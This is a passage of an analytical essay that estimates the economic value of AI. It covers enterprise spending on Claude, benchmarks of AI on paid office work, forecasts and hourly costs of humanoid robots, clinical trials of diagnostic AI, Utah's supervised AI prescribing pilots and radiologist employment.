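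Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $9 billion in the first half of the year, as Mint reported, or about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. The company made an operating loss of $693 million in that period, despite a small operating profit in the second quarter.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received $12 billion, or 74% of its revenue, from more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). These customers include more than half of the 500 largest US companies. On average, each spends about $2 million a year, which is a lot for one supplier's software but would employ only twenty professionals at $100,000 each. Since these companies may have tens of thousands of staff, the spending is so far very small compared with their payrolls.

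The prospectus also contains case studies, which the sceptical investment newsletter Cabot Wealth reviewed. The most impressive are in software and the life sciences. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb used to take two months to answer a question using real-world medical evidence, and now takes five minutes. At the software company Salesforce, effective output per developer rose by 151% in a year.

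Gains elsewhere are small. PayPal's sales staff save an average of 45 minutes a week. In a 300-user pilot at the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organization, each user saved about an hour and a half. Lawyers at 31 firms saved 4.3 hours a week with software from Legora, a legal AI company, but they could not have billed those hours to clients.

Cabot Wealth concludes from this that Claude offers most knowledge workers little. That seems too harsh, because small savings add up across so many people. One hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and 2.5% of $40 trillion is $1 trillion a year. If every knowledge worker saved as much time as PayPal's sales staff, the time would be worth $750 billion. But Anthropic chose these examples to impress investors, and the average customer has probably gained less.

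Customers may pay less for the time than it is worth. If an hour of a salesperson's time costs $50, 45 minutes a week is worth about $1,900 over 50 working weeks. The consulting firm Accenture has capped its own spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, or $348 a year, although staff can exceed the cap by charging the cost to a particular budget. A billion subscriptions at that price would bring in $348 billion a year, less than 1% of $40 trillion.

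### Tests on paid work

The payroll argument depends on AI finishing jobs. If an employee has to check all of the AI's work and repair half of it, the employer is still paying the employee, and the AI is a tool rather than a replacement. Several tests now use paid work, and the results depend heavily on how much of the job the test includes.

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a follow-up with longer projects in consulting,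 finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The original version of GDPval favors AI because the model receives the files and clear instructions, and produces a single document. Real employees spend much of their time finding out what someone wants and where the information is.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs, is harder. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers did for pay, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, so such results go out of date quickly. Many of the projects are in animation, architecture, product design and other visual fields, so the score probably understates how well AI would do on spreadsheets and reports.

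Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and staff held them to the standards they use for one another. According to Hong and colleagues, AI failed every task in February, when a senior Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job. The best models had reached 65% by October, but all six models still fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test.

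A score of 65% does not mean the AI has done 65% of the job. If an article meets two-thirds of the requirements, an editor still has to read all of it to find what is missing. If a report takes a person ten hours and correcting the AI's draft takes three, the AI saves seven hours. If correcting it takes nine, hardly anyone would pay for the draft. Moving from 65% to 95% could therefore be worth much more than moving from 35% to 65%, and the payroll argument may suddenly start to hold for a kind of work where it had failed for years.

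Reliability matters for the same reason. In a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, IBTimes UK reported. A user who asks once cannot tell whether the question is one the model reliably gets right, and so has to check every answer that matters. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

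*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to tests that choose occupations by their share of GDP. It argues that AI's value is concentrated in a few fields and will become more so, and that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Its own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

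AI sellers may earn much less than $40 trillion from this market, even if AI does well on tests of office work. A trading firm may pay almost anything for a slightly better model, but an office that processes routine permits will take the cheapest one that works, so its payroll may bring the seller very little even though it counts toward the $40 trillion. Most jobs also include work away from the screen. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. A chatbot could do far less a few years ago, but the business still has to find people who will buy the newsletter.

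## Robots that do human work

AI needs a robot body to do most work other than knowledge work, such as stacking shelves, wiring a house or lifting a patient out of bed. If the world's wages come to about $50 trillion a year and knowledge workers earn $17 trillion to $33 trillion of that, other workers earn the remaining $17 trillion to $33 trillion.

Most of the large forecasts are for humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. Their makers hope to sell one machine that can work in buildings designed for people and switch between jobs.

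### The forecasts and their revisions

Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for 2035 twice. Its first report, *Humanoid robot*, forecast a market of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years, or up to $154 billion if makers solved every problem of design, cost and public acceptance. A year later, *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024) raised the main forecast to $38 billion, with sales of 1.4 million robots in 2035, four times the earlier forecast for sales.

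Progress in AI had surprised the bank's analysts most, because robots were starting to learn whole tasks instead of following rules written by engineers. The cost of parts for an advanced robot had also fallen 40% in a year, from about $250,000 to $150,000, while the bank had expected a fall of 15–20%. Investment was growing, and the new forecast also counted simpler, cheaper robots. The average price implied by the forecast rose from about $17,000 to $27,000, even though cheaper parts and simpler robots should both have lowered it.

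Du and Isayama compared their estimate of 1.4 million robots sold in one year with possible demand. If robots took over 5% to 15% of the jobs in car making, coal mining, disaster rescue, nuclear maintenance and hazardous chemicals, employers would need 1.1 million to 3.5 million robots in total. But if sales stayed at 1.4 million a year for the five years that Goldman expects a robot to last, 7 million robots would be in use, so makers would soon need customers in other industries.

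Goldman's 2026 revision raised its 2035 forecast much further, to $138 billion and 6.5 million robots, according to El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones que ya eligió a sus acciones*. Goldman cited better AI models, more private and government money, and faster trials and production by companies. It expects warehouses to be the first large customers, followed by car factories, where people still do most of the final assembly and wiring. It expects the average price to fall to $21,349, including $13,505 for parts. The difference across 6.5 million robots is $51 billion, which has to cover assembly, research, selling and any profit.

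The research firm Interact Analysis forecasts only $15 billion in revenue in 2035, from just over 700,000 robots (*Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035*, 2026). Goldman's forecast implies almost the same price per robot, so the two differ mainly in the number of robots sold. Other forecasts are higher than Goldman's. Barclays' *Robots roll out economies rewire* forecasts $200 billion in 2035, and Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) up to $750 billion.

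Market estimates in the trillions of dollars are forecasts for 2050. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) expects about a billion humanoid robots by then, 90% of them in industry and commerce, and a market of $5 trillion, or more exactly $4.7 trillion a year, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts $7 trillion with only 650 million humanoids. RBC forecasts $9 trillion, plus about $3 trillion for software, according to Ecuyer (2025) in *Ai: The Dawn of the Humanoid Robot Economy*.

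In 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its figure to $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). It still expected a billion robots, including 302.3 million in China, so the whole increase comes from higher revenue per robot. Since robots were getting cheaper, the most likely explanation is that the new figure includes more services or more frequent replacement.

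| Forecast | Year | Size per year | Robots | Size divided by robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, first version | 2035 | $6 billion | 350,000 sold | $17,000 per robot sold |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 2035 | $38 billion | 1.4 million sold | $27,000 per robot sold |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 2035 | $138 billion | 6.5 million sold | $21,000 per robot sold |
| Interact Analysis, 2026 | 2035 | $15 billion | 700,000 sold | $21,000 per robot sold |
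| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 2050 | $4.7 trillion | 1 billion in use | $4,700 per robot in use |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | 2050 | $7.5 trillion | 1 billion in use | $7,500 per robot in use |
| Citi, 2024 | 2050 | $7 trillion | 650 million in use | $10,800 per robot in use |

In the Morgan Stanley podcast *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (2025), Adam Jonas, who led the bank's work on the subject, gives a larger estimate of $40 trillion a year. He multiplies the world's 4 billion workers by $10,000 each, and calls this a more accurate way to think about the potential. This is a wage bill, so it has the weaknesses shown in the bookkeeping example. It also includes office workers, whom an employer could replace without buying a robot. Excluding them would cut the total by between a third and two-thirds.

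### Checking the $4.7 trillion

Morgan Stanley describes its forecast in two ways. One sentence of its summary includes repair, maintenance and suppliers' sales in the $5 trillion, and another adds them on top. Jonas says that the figure is the value of the robots sold into a population of a billion. If he is right, and the population has stopped growing, then

yearly revenue per robot in use = price / working life

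and $4.7 trillion over a billion robots is $4,700 each. Morgan Stanley expects a robot to cost $50,000 in rich countries by 2050 and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. A $50,000 robot would have to last almost 11 years to bring in $4,700 a year, and a $15,000 robot just over three. With Goldman's five-year life, the average price would have to be $23,500. That is what buyers would pay on average if about a quarter of the robots sold at the high price and the rest at the low one, so the forecast is consistent with itself.

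If the number of robots were still growing by 10% a year in 2050, makers would sell about 240 million a year instead of 200 million, and an average price of $19,600 would be enough. The Chinese maker Unitree already sells its robots for about $25,000 on average, so the forecast's price is easier to reach than its billion robots. Morgan Stanley expects 13 million in use in 2035, and that number would have to grow by a third every year for 15 years to reach a billion. The 2035 figure is also uncertain, since Barclays thinks China alone may have up to 24 million by then.

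The other two forecasts for 2050 imply more expensive robots. If each robot lasts five years, the $7.5 trillion forecast implies an average price of $37,500, and Citi's $7 trillion forecast implies $54,000, although Citi says it has allowed for falling prices. Lower prices could still fit these forecasts if robots are replaced sooner, their number is growing quickly, or sales of services are large.

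### What an hour of robot work costs

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and runs for 4,000 hours a year, or 11 hours a day, for five years. That is $2.50 an hour. Repairs, power and software at $10,000 a year add another $2.50. If the robot works at half a person's speed, an employer needs two robot hours to replace one human hour, so the cost doubles again to $10. In general,

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price / life + upkeep) / (hours per year × speed)

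where speed is 1 for a robot that works as fast as a person. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $10.00 |
| The price falls to $25,000 | $7.50 |
| The robot lasts ten years | $7.50 |
| Upkeep falls to $5,000 a year | $7.50 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $5.00 |
| The robot works at a quarter of a person's speed | $20.00 |
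| The robot runs for only 2,000 hours a year | $20.00 |

A robot's speed and working hours matter most because they determine how much work the whole cost is spread over, while the purchase price is only part of that cost. Even a free robot running at half speed would cost $5 for each hour's worth of full-speed work, the same as a $50,000 robot running at full speed. Doubling a robot's speed would help customers more than halving its price, though forecasters write mainly about falling prices.

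The calculation leaves out the cost of human help, which could matter more than anything in the table. If one person who earns $25 an hour supervises five robots, that adds $5 to each robot hour. If the robots work at half human speed, this becomes $10 per human-equivalent hour, and the total rises to $20.

In a rich country, where a worker might earn $25 an hour, the robot that costs $10 an hour is clearly worth buying. It does one full-time job, saving $50,000 a year in pay for $10,000 in upkeep, so it pays for itself in 15 months. Citi has published payback periods as short as 36 weeks, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). With the numbers used here, a robot would have to work about 80% as fast as a person to pay for itself that quickly. The robot that needs a minder saves only $5 an hour, and a little more downtime would eliminate that saving.

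The robot has no market in a poor country at these prices. Someone who earns $2,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work costs $1 an hour, while even a $15,000 robot that works at full speed, with upkeep of $3,000 a year, costs $1.50 an hour. At Jonas's world average of $10,000 per worker, or about $5 an hour, the $50,000 robot breaks even only if it works as fast as a person. This is a problem for any forecast of a billion robots, because so many of the world's workers earn less than that average.

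Analysts tend to assume much better robots than the one in the example. Morgan Stanley estimates that one robot costing $5 an hour could do the work of two people who earn $25 each, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. That is $2.50 per human-equivalent hour, a quarter of the cost in the example. Du and Isayama also assumed a robot twice as efficient as a worker. Longer hours may explain part of the doubling, since a robot that runs at full speed for 4,000 hours a year does two full-time jobs.

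Customers today pay far more. Some companies rent out humanoids for about $30 an hour, according to Dünya's *Goldman Sachs pazar hedefini 6 kat büyüttü*. If a robot works at half a person's speed, the customer pays about $60 for the work a person does in an hour, so these customers are probably paying to learn what the robots can do rather than to save on wages.

### Sales so far

Companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2024, according to the research firm Omdia (cited in The Daily Upside's *The $5 Trillion Question*). Barclays counted about 15,000 installations, 85% of them in China (cited in iStart's *AI gets physical*). The counts for individual companies are less reliable. Omdia ranked the Chinese maker AgiBot first with 5,168 robots, but Dünya reports about 5,500 for Unitree.

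Sales are growing faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It later doubled that to 28,000 and then raised it to 50,000, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* (2026). This number includes only robots sold to customers, not prototypes or robots that makers use themselves. Goldman expects 75,000 worldwide.

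A robot that has been sold hasn't necessarily taken over a job. Chinese companies are testing humanoids in factories, convenience stores and restaurants, but Interact Analysis found in May that employers were not yet using them at scale anywhere. In a Morgan Stanley survey of Chinese executives, described by Ecuyer, 62% said they were likely to adopt humanoids within three years, but only 23% were satisfied with the current products. The executives most wanted improvements in dexterity, functions and price.

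Prices have fallen quickly. AgiBot's basic model costs $14,000. Unitree's robots sell for $25,000 on average with a gross margin of about 60%, so each costs roughly $10,000 to make. Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast assumed a starting cost of $200,000 in rich countries, falling to $150,000 in 2028. These figures aren't directly comparable, since many of the cheap robots can't do the work that the expensive ones are meant for. Goldman expects advanced models to still cost about $50,000 in 2035. Unitree's margin may not last, because Morgan Stanley has warned of excessive competition and, later, too many factories.

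Tesla's ambitions far exceed its output. According to Maliarenko's *$25 trillion in revenue*, its chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested in 2025 that the company could one day earn $30 trillion a year from robots. Musk has given a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. To reach that figure at $30,000 each, Tesla would have to sell a billion robots a year, as many as Morgan Stanley expects to be in use worldwide in 2050. Tesla came ninth in Omdia's ranking of 2025 shipments. AgiBot alone accounted for 5,168 of the 13,000 robots shipped, and seven other companies shipped at least as many as Tesla, so Tesla can't have shipped more than about 1,000.

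Musk has since said that Optimus will not go on sale to the public until the end of 2027. Tesla is building production lines for the robot at its factory in Fremont, California, according to *Humanoide Roboter Aktien* (2026). Tesla's more modest plan to sell a million humanoids by 2035 would fit easily within Goldman's forecast.

### Tests and the sceptics' case

The most impressive recent result comes from Google DeepMind. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), it reported that a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

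Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. If the robot fails once in 25 attempts, and a person needs ten times as long to fix each failure as to do the task, fixing failures takes up 40% of the labour the robot was supposed to save. At 99%, it takes up 10%. Some robot makers say they have passed 99% on particular tasks, according to Freedom Bunker's *BTIG Spots "Real-World Evidence" Humanoid Robots Are Entering The Workforce* (2026), but they were presenting at a forum run by one of their own investors and had a strong incentive to choose their best tasks. Even a 99% success rate means 10,000 failures in a million attempts. According to a Goldman report from October, industrial manufacturing requires "six-sigma" reliability, which usually means about three failures per million.

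General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a general-purpose model, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle.

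Hands are the main technical problem. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argued in the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots can't learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, because videos don't record touch. Goldman's October report, based on a call with a robotics engineer and summarised in The Tribune's *AI robotics may need 10 million hours of interaction data*, makes a similar point. Video filmed from a worker's point of view can teach a robot what the task is, but it doesn't record force or contact. Robots also can't yet see precisely enough for work at the scale of a millimetre, so they keep trying until something fits.

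The report estimates that general-purpose robots need about 10 million hours of good data on physical interaction. In a year, 2,500 robots working 4,000 hours each would record that much, and makers sold several times that many robots in 2025. The difficulty is quality, since a robot that dances on a stage or fumbles with boxes produces little useful data for training the next model. Makers therefore value early customers highly. The American company Apptronik treats its programmes with Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO as a way to collect experience, and it also runs what it calls a data factory.

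The same Goldman report puts robots' ability to handle objects at about the stage self-driving cars had reached before 2015, or around 2017–18 by a stricter standard of reliability. Goldman expects robots to progress two to four times faster than cars did. At that rate, robots would make the equivalent of ten years of self-driving progress in two and a half to five years, early enough for Goldman's 2035 forecast.

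Safety risks could delay the most valuable uses. Ecuyer notes that Digit, a humanoid that carries containers in warehouses, has to work in partly separated areas. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because it can fall on them. Warehouses can keep people that far away, but a robot has to touch an old person to help them out of bed. Morgan Stanley expects only 80 million humanoids in homes by 2050, less than a tenth of the total it forecasts. Short battery life is a smaller obstacle. Humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, but some can already swap their own batteries.

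It is also unclear why a working robot should look like a person. Amazon already has more than a million robots in over 300 buildings, and nearly all are simpler than humanoids. According to Økonomisk Ugebrev's *Stor analyse fra Goldman*, Goldman found that many makers currently prefer a wheeled base and grippers with two or three fingers, which can handle 70–90% of industrial uses. Legs and five-fingered hands add cost and parts that can break.

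Apptronik replies that customers will pay for versatility. In a warehouse, goods arrive and leave at different times of day, so a machine that can only unload trucks is idle much of the time. A robot that can also pack orders runs for more hours, and by the calculation above, doubling the hours halves the cost. The argument is sound, but it favours any robot that can do many tasks, with or without legs. Apptronik itself designs the arms separately from the part that moves the robot around, and considers two arms the most versatile arrangement. If robots with arms and wheels take most of the work, the forecasts for humanoids will be far too high, even if AI does as much physical work as the optimists expect.

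## Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is mostly knowledge work, so AI can do much of it without a robot body. Diagnosis is worth far more than clinicians are paid for it, because a correct diagnosis can save a life. Forecasts often confuse three quantities: sales of diagnostic software, the cost of the time clinicians spend on diagnosis, and the health patients gain from fewer errors and easier access.

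The world market for AI in radiology, the branch of medicine that reads X-rays and other scans, was $794 million in 2025, according to Mehr News' *پیش بینی آینده رادیولوژیستها باوجود هوش مصنوعی*, which also gives a forecast of $7.2 billion for 2035. Forecasts like this cover what hospitals and clinics pay for radiology software, but not the pay of the people who read the scans or the value of finding an illness early. They probably also leave out the general-purpose chatbots that many people ask about their symptoms. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that 1,041 of the 1,357 medical devices with AI that the US regulator has approved are for radiology. Even if those 1,041 devices accounted for the whole world market in 2025, their sales would average less than $800,000 each.

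Clinicians' time costs much more. About 37,500 radiologists work in the United States, according to WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?*, and they earn an average of $571,000 a year, so their combined wages are about $21 billion a year. Some of that pays for treatment rather than diagnosis. Other doctors' diagnostic work is harder to price, because they usually diagnose and treat in the same visit.

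The value of better health could be even larger. Jones values a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, preventing 2,100 deaths a year would be worth as much as the total pay of US radiologists. The number of deaths AI could prevent is very uncertain, so the last row of the table is only an illustration.

| Quantity | Per year |
|---|---|
| World sales of radiology AI, 2025 | $0.8 billion |
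| Pay of US radiologists | $21 billion |
| Health gained if better diagnosis prevented 10,000 deaths | $100 billion |

### Tests on difficult cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and AI on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or AI started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else. A separate model with access to the case file answered questions and gave out test results, and every test had a price.

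On the 56 most recent of 304 cases, 21 British and American generalists made the right diagnosis 20% of the time, at an average cost of $2,963 per case. Across all 304 cases, OpenAI's o3 model was right 79% of the time, at an average cost of $7,850. Microsoft's researchers then had o3 play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis and another who vetoed wasteful tests. The panel was right 80% of the time at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% of the time at $7,184. Running the model cost only about 15 cents per case.

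The test put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up or consult a specialist. A more serious limitation is that every patient was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and an AI catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people, about 50 of every 51 people it flags are healthy.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors read the same records and listed the likely diagnoses. Using the records from patients' arrival, o1 listed the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors. Using the records up to admission to a ward, the gap was smaller,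 with o1 at 82% and the doctors at 79% and 70%. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

Current models are probably better than o1, but the test covered only written information. Doctors also look at and listen to their patients, and in an emergency they often have to decide who needs treatment first without yet knowing the diagnosis.

Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found that language models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data, but failed more than 80% of the time to draw up an appropriate list of possibilities. This seems to contradict the Boston result, probably because Brodeur's graders checked whether the list included the right answer, and a list can do so while omitting other dangerous possibilities. In a separate experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, an early version of o1 was not significantly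 better than doctors at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

Doctors may also gain little from having access to the AI. In an earlier experiment that Brodeur and colleagues use for comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on six cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. A hospital that buys AI to help its doctors may therefore see much less improvement than tests of the AI alone suggest.

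### Trials in clinics

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed patients by text chat at a primary care clinic. Its lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were about as good overall as those of the clinic's doctors, although it could not see the patients' records. The study tested whether using the system was safe and practical, but did not test whether patients recovered faster.

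The best evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 of the clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without the AI. Officers with the AI had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences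 between clinics and clinicians, the AI appeared to prevent about five failures per 1,000 patients, though the data are also compatible with no benefit.

One reason may be that clinicians often ignored good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. There was also little room for improvement, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Fourteen days is too short to show the benefit of catching cancer or heart disease early, and the trial had too few deaths (six) to show whether the AI saves lives. The AI did not save clinicians time, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

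The AI cost four cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each one costs $8 to prevent, a low price for almost any health system. But even a seller that charged 40 cents per patient, ten times the AI's cost, would earn only $400,000 from a million patients.

### From accuracy to revenue

Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. A hospital that buys AI still has to pay the radiologist, so the AI's value comes mainly from saving the radiologist time. Rad AI sells software that writes the conclusions of radiology reports and, according to its co-founder, saves close to an hour per shift. If a shift lasts eight hours, the saved time is worth about $71,000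 a year per radiologist, or $2.7 billion nationwide. That is more than three times the world's current spending on radiology AI, but only an eighth of US radiologists' pay.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are real. He told Knowable Magazine that even an AI more reliable than a radiologist on average will make some mistakes a person would not.

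An engineering professor told Eadicicco that a new tool can take around eight years to develop, test and get approved by the US regulator, and its underlying model may be badly out of date by then.

Liability is also unsettled. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says that a doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm it causes, but that courts have not decided whether an AI company would be too. Doctors who could be sued for the AI's mistakes have good reason to check everything it does, which uses up much of the saving.

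### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing how much of this checking it can safely remove. In October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions there that an AI writes after scanning the patient's face and asking about their medical history. The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels. The app costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

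HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes supervision that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

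The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the next stage only if the doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never failed to block a case it should have, such as a pregnant patient's. A severe side effect returns the system to full review. A doctor's name still appears on every prescription, and the company must have insurance or set money aside for malpractice claims.

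Nolla's business probably depends on reaching the later stages. If a review takes five minutes and a doctor costs $150 an hour, each review costs $12.50. Two reviews would then cost $25, about five months of the app's basic fee. Having a doctor check only one prescription in ten would reduce the average cost to $1.25 per prescription.

The agreement rate depends on how the state counts it. Doctronic, another company in Utah, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The rate was 97% if approval by either the first or a second doctor counted as agreement, so the system would pass a 95% test only by this second method. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the recommendations, although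 the state has started an independent check.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The state let the pilot continue but removed two drugs. The state now also requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before supervision of that group can loosen.

A third company, Legion, faces stricter limits. Doctors must agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Even meeting these thresholds would be weak evidence about rare harms. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 cases on average, there would be a 29% chance of seeing none in those 1,250.

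### Why there are still radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. A young doctor later wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

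The United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it did then. Their average pay rose by 9% in the year to 2025, and their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Hinton has since said he was speaking only about analysing images. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Whether the advice was right depended on much more than accurate AI, because hospitals also had to be able to use the AI without a radiologist.

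One interpretation is that AI complements radiologists' work. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists who spend less time on scans spend more on their other duties, such as advising colleagues and monitoring patients. Jones says that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay, because the remaining tasks are weak links that limit output. AI has also helped make scans cheaper and faster, which increases demand for them.

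But reading scans is likely to be a larger part of the job for radiologists who do no interventional work (procedures guided by scans). Half of radiologists did none in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

The other reading is that AI will replace radiologists later than Hinton expected. Global spending on radiology AI is less than 4% of what the United States pays its radiologists, so AI has probably taken over little of their work. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and AI halves that time. Hospitals would then need 30% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, and the number of scans would have to rise by 43% to keep every radiologist employed.

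At the growth rate of 2018 to 2025, that would take about 11 years. But WFTV cites a forecast that demand for scans will rise by at most 27% by 2055, while the number of radiologists grows to 47,000. Hospitals would then need only about 33,000 of them, ignoring today's shortage. The past decade is good evidence that AI can take over parts of a job without reducing employment, but weak evidence about AI that can do the whole job. Herpfer also makes an exception for AGI.

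### Whether cheaper diagnosis saves money

A cheaper diagnosis can still raise health spending if it leads to more tests and treatment. In Nori and colleagues' experiment, o3 on its own spent more than two and a half times as much as the doctors, while the version with a panel and a budget spent about 20% less than the doctors. Brodeur told Fortune that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can harm patients. So how much AI adds to spending will depend partly on whether its designers and buyers make it take costs into account.

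The Kenyan trial found no sign that AI leads to more treatment. Clinicians with the AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance. ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026) also reports lower antibiotic spending in an exploratory analysis. But these patients had already come to a clinic, so the trial could not show how many more people would seek care if a diagnosis cost almost nothing.

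Nolla's prices suggest that this could matter more. Suppose 100 people with acne each pay $200 a year for a visit to a dermatologist. If they switch to the app at $60 a year, they save $14,000 in total. A new patient who would not otherwise have sought treatment pays $60 for the app and $600 for a year of treatment, at the $50 a month that HealthDay gives for custom-mixed medicines. It would take 22 such patients to cancel out the saving. The extra spending could still be worthwhile if the treatment cleared their acne, but only $60 of each new patient's $660 would pay for the AI.

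## Treatments for cognitive decline

Dementia is a loss of memory and thinking that worsens over time, until people can no longer look after themselves. Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60–70% of cases. Dementia is a common example of a huge market for AI in medicine, because it has many patients, their care is expensive and it has no cure. Since a cure has no existing market, estimates of its value start from the harm dementia does.

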